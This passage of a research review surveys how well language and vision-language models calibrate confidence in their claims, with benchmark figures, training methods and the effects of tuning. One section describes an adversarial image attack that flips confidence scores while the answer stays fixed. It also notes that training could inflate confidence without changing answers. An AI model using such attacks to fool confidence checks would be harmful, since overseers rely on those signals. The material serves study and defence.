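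The two versions of sampling differ only in whether they count biographies that don't mention the claim, but this makes a large difference to the score. Suppose a biography mentions an invented prize, one of the 20 new biographies repeats it, and the other 19 don't mention prizes. Counting all 20 gives a confidence of 0.05, while leaving out those 19 gives 1.0. Made-up details often disappear from the next version without being contradicted, so omission is useful evidence against a claim. However, counting omissions also gives low scores to true but minor details.

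On LongFact, the ratings had the lowest ECE in the table but a weak AUROC. This is possible because most of the claims were true, so a model that rates almost everything 8 or 9 out of 10 will match the share of true claims without separating true claims from false ones. That share was probably close to 86%. A constant confidence equal to the share of true claims, a, has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.120 when a is 86%, and the ratings also had a Brier score of 0.120. Sampling had more than twice the ECE on LongFact, but a better AUROC and a slightly better Brier score, 0.114.

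The ratings were much less well calibrated where fewer claims were true. In Llama3-8B's biographies, 47.5% of the claims were true on average, and the ratings had an ECE of 0.268. A low ECE on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell when it is wrong. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* reports an extreme case, in which a recalibrated baseline for Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.013 on trivia questions but an AUROC of 0.495, slightly worse than guessing.

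Larger models gave much better ratings. On biographies, the ECE of the ratings fell from 0.268 to 0.106 between Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and from 0.415 to 0.114 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B. Sampling's results barely changed with size. On biographies, its ECE for Llama3-70B was again 0.100, and its AUROC was 0.825, well above the ratings' 0.732. On WildHallu, however, the same model's ratings ranked claims slightly better than sampling did, with an AUROC of 0.812 against 0.783. Part of sampling's advantage over direct ratings may therefore be limited to small models.

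Position in the text affected the signals in different ways. The study divided the claims of each answer, in order, into five equal parts. P(True) and the ratings fell steadily through the text. Sampling consistency was lowest in the middle, probably because answers tend to open and close with general statements that recur in every sampled version, such as that a person is famous. Earlier work with token probabilities had found that confidence rises through a text. With the same threshold, the three kinds of signal would therefore flag claims in different parts of a text.

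Because the signals differ so much, combining them helps. The study's best method for biographies takes a weighted average of two scores A and B, then shifts the weights according to how far apart they are. Written out, this amounts to

combined confidence = weighted average − γ(A − B)²

where γ is a small constant such as 0.1. Two scores of 0.9 and 0.3 with equal weights give 0.6 − 0.036 = 0.564, so disagreement counts as a reason for doubt. Applied to Llama3-8B's sampling consistency and ratings, this method reached an AUROC of 0.852 and an ECE of 0.041 on biographies, and 0.883 and 0.043 on WildHallu. Its weights came from a separate validation set. A harmonic mean, which has no weights to tune, already reached AUROCs of 0.840 and 0.870, so most of the gain in ranking doesn't depend on tuning. Combining two signals of the same type, such as ratings and P(True), brought no improvement.

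### How much of the response-level advantage is arithmetic

The study's main result is that models look better calibrated by response than by claim. For Llama3-8B's sampling consistency on biographies, the ECE was 0.056 by response and 0.100 by claim, and the Brier scores were 0.033 and 0.178. But a response's confidence is the average confidence of its claims, and its label is the share of its claims that are true, so averaging shrinks the errors whatever the model does.

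For the Brier score the effect is unavoidable. Let e be the error on a claim, meaning its confidence minus its 0-or-1 label. For a response with M claims,

claim-level Brier = (1/M) × Σ e²

response-level Brier = ((1/M) × Σ e)²

Apart from small effects of weighting long and short responses differently, the Brier score is never worse by response than by claim, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Suppose a response has one true and one false claim, both with confidence 0.5. The errors are −0.5 and 0.5, so the claim-level score is 0.25, the same as for a model that answers 0.5 to everything. The errors average to 0, so the response-level score is a perfect 0.

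If the claims' errors were independent and averaged zero, averaging over M claims would divide the Brier score by M. With 25 claims, about the number per response that Bouchard and colleagues report for other models, the score would fall from 0.178 to 0.007. The measured 0.033 is almost five times as large. An error shared by all the claims in a response, including any general over- or underconfidence, would explain the difference if it made up about 15% of the average squared error. Shared errors limit how much a self-grader gains from averaging over many claims.

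Averaging over a response's claims lowers ECE only when the errors go in both directions. Suppose 80% of the claims with confidence 0.9 are true, and 40% of those with confidence 0.3. The claim-level ECE is 0.10. A response with equal numbers of both has an average confidence of 0.6, and on average 60% of its claims are true, so the errors cancel. When a signal is overconfident almost everywhere, little cancels. The ECE of Llama3-8B's ratings on biographies, for example, was 0.268 by claim and 0.257 by response. ECE is sometimes slightly higher by response, as with Qwen2-7B's ratings on LongFact, where it was 0.035 by claim and 0.044 by response.

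The pattern can reverse, with claims better calibrated than the larger unit, when the larger unit is graded as either right or wrong. Bouchard and colleagues labeled whole sentences as correct or incorrect, so a single false claim could make a sentence incorrect. Between 35% and 53% of the sentences in their models' biographies were correct, compared with 65% to 79% of the claims. The ECE of verbalized confidence was 0.28 to 0.48 for sentences and 0.09 to 0.23 for claims. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, found the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro on very hard math problems, with a calibration error of 0.431 for whole answers and 0.130 for individual claims.

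The gap between the two levels therefore depends heavily on how the larger unit is scored, and it isn't good evidence about how well a model can judge its own claims.

### What makes claims easy to rank

The choice of questions matters about as much as the choice of signal. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) used token probabilities to rank claims by Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC was 0.691 on biographies, 0.591 on LongFact and 0.541 on FactBench, whose prompts resemble those of real users. The FactBench result is little better than guessing. In another study, of the closely related Llama3-8B, sampling consistency also ranked claims better on biographies (0.831) than on LongFact (0.773). The two studies used different fact-checking methods, so only the order of the datasets is really comparable.

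One likely reason is that some people are much better known than others. Suppose half of a model's claims are about famous people and 90% of these are true, while the other half are about obscure people and only 30% are true. A grader that scores every claim about a famous person 0.9 and every claim about an obscure person 0.3 can't separate true from false claims within any biography. Yet its ECE is 0, and its AUROC over all the claims is 0.81, because claims about famous people are more often true.

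*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* pools the claims from all responses in this way to calculate AUROC, and its biographies cover people of widely varying popularity. It is unclear how much of the 0.831 comes from differences between people. One clue is that the rank correlation between a response's average sampling confidence and its share of true claims was 0.80 on biographies and 0.53 on LongFact. Sampling confidence was therefore better at identifying unreliable biographies than unreliable LongFact answers.

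Results on a dataset that Bouchard and colleagues built also fit this explanation. The dataset covers facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each category, they chose the 100 entries with the longest Wikipedia articles, which leaves out the most obscure subjects. Each model's best AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.72 on this dataset, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies.

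Testing whether a model can find the errors inside a single answer requires comparing claims only with others from the same answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) made this comparison for more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used six tasks that each have exactly one correct output, such as multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a program, or listing all the animals in a passage, so a program can check every item without labeling errors. For many models, the AUROC within an answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. Pooled rankings of whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, were clearly better than pooled rankings of single items.

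These items are numbers, words and letters rather than facts about the world, so the figures may not apply to biographies. But they show that the problem remains even when the labels are perfect. Amit and colleagues also found a reason answers tend to go wrong as a whole. When 15% of the earlier items in an output were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors caused later ones, they altered earlier items in a task that translates DNA letters by a fixed rule, then had the model regenerate a later item. Adding errors reduced the later item's accuracy, and correcting errors increased it by a smaller amount.

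The difference between the two kinds of ranking matters for training because DPO and GRPO usually compare several answers to the same prompt. The grader that only separates famous people from obscure ones would give two biographies of the same person the same score, so it would provide no useful training signal despite its AUROC of 0.81.

The kind of claim also affects how well a model can grade it. Bouchard and colleagues turned each claim into a question, asked the model several times, and measured whether its answers agreed. On biographies, the best AUROCs from this method were only 0.62 to 0.65, well below those from checking whether new biographies support the claim. One of their examples is the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian and a writer, so a question about her profession has several right answers, and disagreement among them doesn't suggest an error.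 Asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. Claims with a single specific answer, such as a date of birth, suit the method better.

Sampling more responses doesn't solve this. In the same experiments, going from one new response to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

### Newer and larger models

Bouchard and colleagues tested five larger models on biographies, and the more accurate models were not better at ranking their true claims above their false ones. The best AUROC was 0.800 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.794 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.783 for GPT-4o mini, 0.759 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.727 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the lowest AUROC even though it had the highest share of true claims, 79%. ECE was rarely below 0.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims, including its own. GPT-4o agreed with about nine in ten of those labels in a check,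 so biased labels are unlikely to explain the results.

Wu and colleagues report claim-level figures for reasoning models (models trained to use chain-of-thought) on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems. They asked each model to split its solution into steps and state its confidence in each one. GPT-5, given the final answer, then judged whether each step was correct. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that smooths over confidence levels instead of sorting them into bins. The last column is a(1 − a), where a is the share of true claims. This is the Brier score a model would get by giving every claim a confidence of a.

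| Model | True claims | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.130 | 0.719 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-max | 88.9% | 0.132 | 0.717 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.210 | 0.601 | 0.211 | 0.177 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.9% | 0.294 | 0.676 | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.8% | 0.456 | 0.617 | 0.419 | 0.247 |

In every row the calibration error is close to the share of false claims, which is the error a model would get by stating complete certainty about everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks much better calibrated than Qwen3-4B mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, and Wu and colleagues give the same explanation for the large models in general. All five models also have a worse Brier score than the constant. Every AUROC is above 0.5, so their confidence contains some information, but it would need to be recalibrated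 with external labels before the numbers meant much.

Reasoning can make token probabilities worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, one trained to reason and one not, and also prompted the ordinary models to reason step by step. In relative terms, reasoning improved accuracy by 78% and ECE by 61% but lowered AUROC by 23%. A drop of that size would take an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.58. The gain in calibration came from the higher accuracy, and a statistical analysis found no further effect of reasoning itself. AUROC fell more in models trained to reason than in models only prompted to.

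A likely explanation is that a reasoning model reaches its answer before it starts writing the final text. The probabilities of the final tokens would then mainly reflect how reliably the model copies that answer, whether or not it is correct. Liu and Wang's results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, fit this explanation. Its token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.512 and 0.542 on all three of their datasets, close to the chance level of 0.5.

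Verbalized confidence doesn't necessarily get worse in the same way, because the model can take its reasoning into account when it states a number. Wu and colleagues also tested models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.748 to 0.783 and its calibration error fell from 0.318 to 0.200, while its accuracy hardly changed. The differences between models from different companies were larger. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.838 and a calibration error of 0.098, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.556 and a calibration error of 0.451. Each question has one answer, so GPT-5's good result doesn't show that it could find the false claims in a biography.

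Most of the available measurements of models released in 2026 cover small ones. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) tested base and tuned versions of 12 models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. It scored the truth of statements in several languages using the probabilities that models assign to text. A single likelihood had an AUROC of 0.631 and an ECE of 0.290. Its Brier score of 0.324 was worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Contrasting two likelihoods raised the AUROC to 0.689 and lowered the ECE to 0.142 and the Brier score to 0.237. Newer small models thus have the same weakness as older ones when the score comes directly from likelihoods.

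In 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included a calibration result, but later releases dropped the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as an illustration, so they may have missed isolated cases. They point out that most of the benchmarks in these reports already have answer keys, so developers would only need to record a confidence for each answer. Calibration is harder to measure on long factual texts because researchers haven't agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for an open-ended answer.

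## Measurements of vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. It converts each image into a series of vectors, which a language model processes along with the input text. The language model has already learned which words tend to go together, so it can be confident in a claim because the words are plausible, even if the image contradicts them. For example, if the image shows a kitchen with an empty stove, the model might mention a kettle and give the word a high probability because descriptions of kitchens often include one.

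A vision-language model can also give a right answer because the words are plausible, without using the image. It may call a banana yellow because bananas usually are, and the failure will only show when the banana is green. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded or Guessing?* that the usual confidence measures can't distinguish such answers from ones based on the image, because they are computed only with the real image in place.

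Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, gradually added noise to the part of the image that contained the evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence based on token probabilities hardly changed. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward for being less confident on the noisy version of an image. After training, noise lowered the model's confidence about four times as much as before on a set of visual math problems. Yet its ECE on the undamaged images only fell from 0.646 to 0.622, so a model can lower its confidence on damaged images and still be badly calibrated on clear ones. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) found the same weakness in medical images, where every model became more overconfident as image quality fell.

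### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

Suppose a model has to find the difference in height between two bars in a chart, one at 60 and the other at 40. It might misread the second bar as 50 and correctly subtract to get 10, or read both bars correctly and make a mistake in the subtraction. A single confidence score doesn't show whether the reading or the subtraction is doubtful.

Vision-language models can perceive an image correctly and still reason poorly about it. *Visual Room 2.0* (2025) looked only at cases where a model had answered all the perception questions about an image correctly. The ten models still failed about 28.6% of the questions that required understanding, and their accuracy on those questions was within about 1.3 percentage points of their usual level.

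Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, isolated the effect of visual input by testing models on IsoBench, which presents the same problem as an image and as text. A mathematical function, for example, appears as a graph or as a formula. They asked each model to reason step by step and then state its confidence. On the math problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with images. It answered 60% of the image versions correctly, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.96. Its accuracy fell much more than its confidence when it was given images. Over all of IsoBench, its ECE was 0.200 with text and 0.431 with images.

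The same study measured verbalized confidence on image, video, factual and math questions. Results on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, and MathVision, a set of visual math problems, show how closely ECE followed the error rate:

| Model | MMMU-Pro: wrong answers / ECE | MathVision: wrong answers / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 26.3% / 0.047 | 44.0% / 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 31.3% / 0.174 | 47.6% / 0.327 |
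| o1 | 29.6% / 0.245 | 49.0% / 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.0% / 0.321 | 57.0% / 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 46.2% / 0.392 | 59.2% / 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.3% / 0.496 | 75.1% / 0.660 |

In the last four rows, the ECE is close to that of a model that is always certain, as it was for the text models on BeyondAIME. The exception is OpenAI's o3, which was only slightly more accurate than o1 on MathVision but had an ECE a quarter as large. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to training that lets o3 and o4-mini use images within their reasoning. The evidence is weak, because only two such models were tested, both from OpenAI, and o4-mini was much less well calibrated than o3.

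Xuan and colleagues also tried to improve calibration by prompting alone. The model first described the image and stated its confidence in the description, then answered the question with that rating in view. On IsoBench's images, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 0.431 to 0.365 and that of the 7B version from 0.467 to 0.424. The larger model's accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which would account for half of the drop in its ECE.

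### Teaching doubt with damaged images

Training can go further than prompting, but it needs target confidence levels. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases these targets on how much noise is added to an image. Two image tools find the object that a question is about and trace its outline, and a program adds noise only inside the outline. The target confidence is 100% with no noise, 50% with half the maximum number of noise steps, and 0% with the maximum number. The model first learns to state these targets through supervised fine-tuning. A round of preference tuning then favors the target c over its opposite, 100% − c. For example, a target of 80% is preferred over 20%, but a target of 50% provides no training signal because the two responses are identical.

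This method produces confidence labels without an answer key, but the labels measure how visible an object is, not whether the answer is true. A clear image gets a target confidence of 100% even if the answer paired with it is wrong.

The tests used POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture, and AMBER, which includes questions about attributes and relations. POPE's adversarial version asks about absent objects that are especially likely to mislead a model. The table gives the ECE before and after training:

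| Model | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | AMBER, attributes | AMBER, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.570 → 0.423 | 0.548 → 0.441 | 0.473 → 0.416 | 0.442 → 0.367 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.412 → 0.405 | 0.477 → 0.395 | 0.469 → 0.395 | 0.442 → 0.400 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.070 → 0.064 | 0.185 → 0.129 | 0.250 → 0.225 | 0.309 → 0.293 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.180 → 0.095 | 0.379 → 0.240 | 0.395 → 0.288 | 0.342 → 0.331 |

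Every figure improved, some only slightly, and both Qwen models remained badly calibrated. Some baselines are also strange. Zhao and colleagues checked how often the answer with the highest stated confidence was correct. For Qwen2-VL on adversarial POPE, this share rose from 4% to 72%. Guessing between yes and no would give 50%, so the 4% probably reflects ties or trouble with the format. Part of the improvement may just come from the model learning how to respond when asked for its confidence.

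The location of the noise mattered. Training Qwen2-VL brought no improvement on the adversarial questions when the noise was added to the whole image instead of the object.

### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a model to describe the image, reason about it, answer, and then state one confidence for the description and another for the reasoning. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which a single low score pulls down more than it would the ordinary average. For example, a confidence of 0.9 in the description and 0.3 in the reasoning gives 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.6.

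An answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but not whether the description is. In place of a label for the description, the method estimates visual certainty from two quantities. It hides 80% of the image in random patches and computes how much the probabilities of the description's tokens change, measured by the KL divergence. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. It also computes the average entropy H of the token probabilities with the full image, which is low when the model has one clear choice at each step. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

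visual certainty = log(KL / H)

To test this estimate, Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-4B write 1,500 image captions and Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each was correct. Visual certainty separated correct captions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

The reward then has three parts. With weights a, b and c, and with "correct" equal to 1 or 0,

reward = a × correct − b × (combined confidence − correct)² − c × (visual confidence − visual target)²

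Only the first two parts require an answer key, because the third part's target is the visual certainty, standardized within each training batch and mapped to a number between 0 and 1. An average description therefore gets a target of about 0.5, whether most descriptions in the batch are right or wrong. The visual part can teach a model to rank its descriptions, but training needs the answer key to match the model's confidence to how often it is right.

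Averaged over 13 benchmarks, training lowered the ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098 and that of the 8B version from 0.401 to 0.071. Results for the 4B model show what each component added:

| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Answer keys, one confidence score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Answer keys, two scores | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
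| Visual certainty reward added | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Doubtful visual tokens penalized more | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two scores helped only when the visual score had its own target. Training on answer keys with a single score accounted for about four fifths of the total fall in ECE. The visual signal contributed less to that fall but clearly improved the ranking.

The trained model's confidence also fell sharply without the image. On DynaMath, a set of visual math problems, removing the image lowered its average confidence from 0.83 to 0.22, compared with a drop from 0.93 to 0.70 for the original 4B model. The trained 4B model was still poorly calibrated on some benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.335 on MMMU-Pro.

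### Confidence for parts of an answer

In *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model states a confidence for its whole answer and for each span, a stretch of text about an object, attribute, count or position that someone could check against the image. If its confidence in the answer is below 0.5, it crops the image to the part that received the most attention and tries again. If its confidence in the second answer is also below 0.5, it abstains.

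Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 50,000 examples. The target confidence for a span is the share of five sampled responses that support it, with help from object and text annotations where these exist. GRPO follows, with eight sampled answers per prompt and a reward that adds up

- accuracy;
- calibration, which penalizes the squared difference between the answer's confidence and its correctness and adds a bonus for lowering the group's ECE;
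- abstention, which gains from "I am not sure" when most of the group's answers are wrong and loses when the question was answerable;
- span confidence, which penalizes the squared difference between each span's confidence and a check of whether the image supports it;
- length, as a small penalty.

All of this depends on external labels except the length penalty and some of the initial span targets. The first three terms require knowing which answers are correct, and the span term relies on annotations, recognized text or simple automatic checks.

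On adversarial POPE, InternVL3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.175 and an AUROC of 0.645 before training. GRPO without the calibration reward worsened these to 0.272 and 0.588, while SAVOR improved them to 0.085 and 0.864. On HallusionBench, which tests visual illusions and misleading questions, SAVOR lowered the ECE from 0.192 to 0.094. SAVOR's ECE was 0.268 without the calibration reward, so the improvement seems to come from that reward.

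Two of Ding and colleagues' results call for caution. They attribute the ECE of 0.272 to overconfidence, but overconfidence alone can't raise the ECE above the error rate. With the least confident tenth of its answers dropped, the model trained with ordinary GRPO was wrong 10.8% of the time, so its overall error rate was below 20%. The 0.272 must therefore reflect a lot of underconfidence, or a mistake. The second result concerns the ECE bonus, which should cancel out because it is the same for all eight answers to a prompt and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Yet removing it reportedly raised the ECE from 0.085 to 0.139, so the actual training may have differed from the description.

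### Does confidence depend on the answer?

Two studies from 2026 test something that a low ECE can't show: whether the confidence is tied to the particular answer that it accompanies.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) try to change a model's confidence without changing its answer. An attacker with full access to the model alters the image, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An altered image counts only if the model's answer stays the same, character for character. The attacker tries to lower confidence when the answer is correct and raise it when the answer is wrong.

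One study tested four models on three sets of short questions, using seven confidence measures that included token probability and classifiers trained on the model's internal states. The median AUROC for each model and question set was between 0.72 and 0.83 on the original images. Under attack it fell to 0.09 or lower, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than correct ones. The AUROC dropped below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of model, question set and measure. An attacker who doesn't know which answers are correct can instead lower every high confidence and raise every low one. This reduced the AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two measures that allowed the test.

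The result is a worst case, because ordinary images don't contain such carefully chosen changes. The main results also don't include verbalized confidence, and the attack changes images, whereas training changes the model. But the attack shows that confidence can change a lot while the answer stays the same. Training that rewards high confidence could therefore raise a model's confidence without changing its answers, even if the model has a low ECE on ordinary images.

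A separate model that checked the answers was harder to fool, as long as the attacker had no access to it. Its average AUROC was 0.655 on the original images and 0.571 on images designed to mislead the first model. With full access to the checking model, the attacker lowered its average AUROC to 0.287.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, do the opposite. They keep the image and question fixed, change what the model has written, and see whether its stated confidence moves. They replace the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version, then compare the probabilities the model gives to each confidence score from 0 to 10. Their measure of the difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows how often it was 0.1 or less, which they count as almost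 no change, on four sets of math problems:

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The calibrated model was therefore less sensitive to its own text than the original. The effect on descriptions was much smaller for the 8B versions, with 64–73% before training and 70–79% after.

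Small changes in confidence aren't always a fault, because confidence should stay the same when both descriptions are accurate. Yang and colleagues therefore built a second test from pairs in which one version contains a known error, such as a wrong count, color or calculation. Averaged over the three parts, Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence was only 0.059 higher with the correct version, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.053 higher after calibration training. For the 8B model, the difference fell from 0.084 to 0.065. Errors in the description of the image had the least effect on confidence.

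They also blocked each model's access to everything it had written, leaving only the image and the question. The original 4B model's average confidence fell by 0.043, while the calibrated model's rose by 0.012. This evidence is weaker because such blocking never occurs in normal use. Expressions of doubt in the text, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", did not systematically lower either model's confidence.

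The calibrated model nevertheless passed the test with missing images. Its confidence seems to depend heavily on the image and the question, and very little on what it wrote about them. A model can achieve a low ECE this way, since it only has to learn which questions it usually gets right. Such confidence is also useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person.

It is much less useful for grading claims. Suppose a photo shows three dogs, and a model writes "three dogs" in one sample and "four dogs" in another. If its confidence reflects how hard the dogs are to count, both claims get nearly the same grade. Such grades would provide little training signal for DPO or GRPO, like those of the grader that only separates famous people from obscure ones.

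### Sentences and objects in descriptions

Almost all of these results concern one answer to one question. Even POPE, which tests for objects, names the object in each question, whereas a model writing a caption chooses which objects to mention. The two tasks can give different results. In the work on OSCAR, a method that trains a model on its own grades, a model mentioned objects that weren't in the image and then, when asked, answered that they were absent. Good calibration on POPE is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence in the objects in its own captions is well calibrated. SAVOR trains a confidence for each span, but all its reported calibration figures use the confidence in the whole answer.

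*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of calibration by sentence. MedGemma-4B, a medical model, wrote reports on chest X-rays and stated a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A language model labeled a sentence as correct if the reference report supported it. Before calibration training, the confidence scores had an ECE of 0.438 and an AUROC of 0.558. Only 44.7% of sentences with a confidence of at least 8 were correct, compared with 42.5% of all sentences.

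They then trained the model with GRPO, using an external label for every sentence. The reward was highest when the stated confidence matched the probability that the sentence was correct, and they trained only the confidence scores, not the text. The ECE fell to 0.239 and the AUROC rose to 0.633. Sentences with a confidence of at least 8 were now correct 56.0% of the time, but they made up only a third of the total. Even after this training, only 64.2% of the sentences given a 10 were correct, and just 53 of 6,317 sentences got that score.

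Before training, whole reports looked worse calibrated than sentences, with an ECE of 0.642. Average confidence was similar at both levels, but whole reports were scored on a stricter measure and averaged only 0.26. After training, the ECE for whole reports fell to 0.106.

*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers more than 81,000 labeled claims about images from eight models. Either the model that made a claim or another model scores it, and a filter removes claims with low scores. *IntroConformal* (2026) takes its scores from the model's internal signals alone. Both use conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to set a filter threshold that limits the remaining errors. This can work even if the scores are uncalibrated, so a successful filter isn't evidence of calibration.

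SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition, comes closer to measuring calibration within descriptions. Several people marked the hallucinated spans in each response, and the share who marked a span gives a probability to compare with a detector's confidence. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the English training responses contained at least one such span. Most of the spans described things that weren't in the image or wrongly described things that were. In *SpanCalib-VLM*, Abebe and Moslem (2026) found that vision-language models fine-tuned for this task located errors well but were overconfident. Replacing their confidence with that of a smaller, separate classifier gave a correlation of 0.41 with the human probabilities on validation data. The detectors see only the image, the prompt and the response, so the competition measures the confidence of outside graders, not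 that of the model that wrote the text.

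## What preference tuning does to calibration

Most of the models in the claim-by-claim measurements had already been through preference tuning, so their results don't show how much of their miscalibration it caused. Measuring that requires comparing the same model before and after tuning. There is a theoretical reason to expect tuning to harm calibration, since it concentrates a model's probabilities on outputs that earn reward, whether or not they are true.

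The best-known comparison is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). It uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and plots the probability GPT-4 gave each option against how often that option was right. The two matched closely before tuning, but calibration was much worse afterwards, even though RLHF had made GPT-4 considerably more accurate on TruthfulQA, the test built from common misconceptions. *DiCal* (2026) shows the same change on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B, which was well calibrated before tuning and overconfident after it.

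Kadavath and colleagues had already seen this problem in 2022, in a model tuned by RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and they found a simple correction, which was to adjust the model's temperature. A temperature T raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two options and T = 2.5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and 0.80 becomes 0.64. This one setting largely fixed the tuned model's calibration on three different evaluations, so tuning seems to have sharpened the probabilities in much the same way on all three. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature can correct.

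Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, looked for a better signal in models that were already tuned. Commercial models such as ChatGPT didn't reveal their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that gave the most common one. They treat this as an estimate of the model's probability, but it is a form of sampling consistency. They compared it with verbalized confidence, asking either for one guess and its probability or for four guesses with a probability each. The table gives the ECE for the share of samples, one guess and four guesses, in that order:

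| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

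Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the share of samples that gave the same answer, but on SciQ most of the improvement came from making the model consider four answers. With a single guess, stated confidence was barely better calibrated for the two OpenAI models and slightly worse for Claude 2. Better calibration also didn't always mean better ranking, since on TriviaQA the share of samples separated Llama-2's right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did.

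Temperature scaling helped less here than it did for Kadavath and colleagues. Fitting a temperature to ChatGPT's sample shares on SciQ lowered the ECE only from 0.256 to 0.180. One likely reason is that raising a share to a power leaves it unchanged when it is 1, as it is whenever all ten samples agree.

These tables compare two signals within tuned models, so they don't show that tuning leaves stated confidence unharmed. Tian and colleagues compared the base version of Llama-2-70B with the tuned chat version and found that the chat version's token probabilities were generally worse in both calibration and ranking.

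### Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues tracked LLaMA-7B through each stage of tuning and attributed the loss of calibration to a different stage. They first applied instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good responses, and then proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. At each stage they measured calibration on the next token of ordinary text, on the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU.

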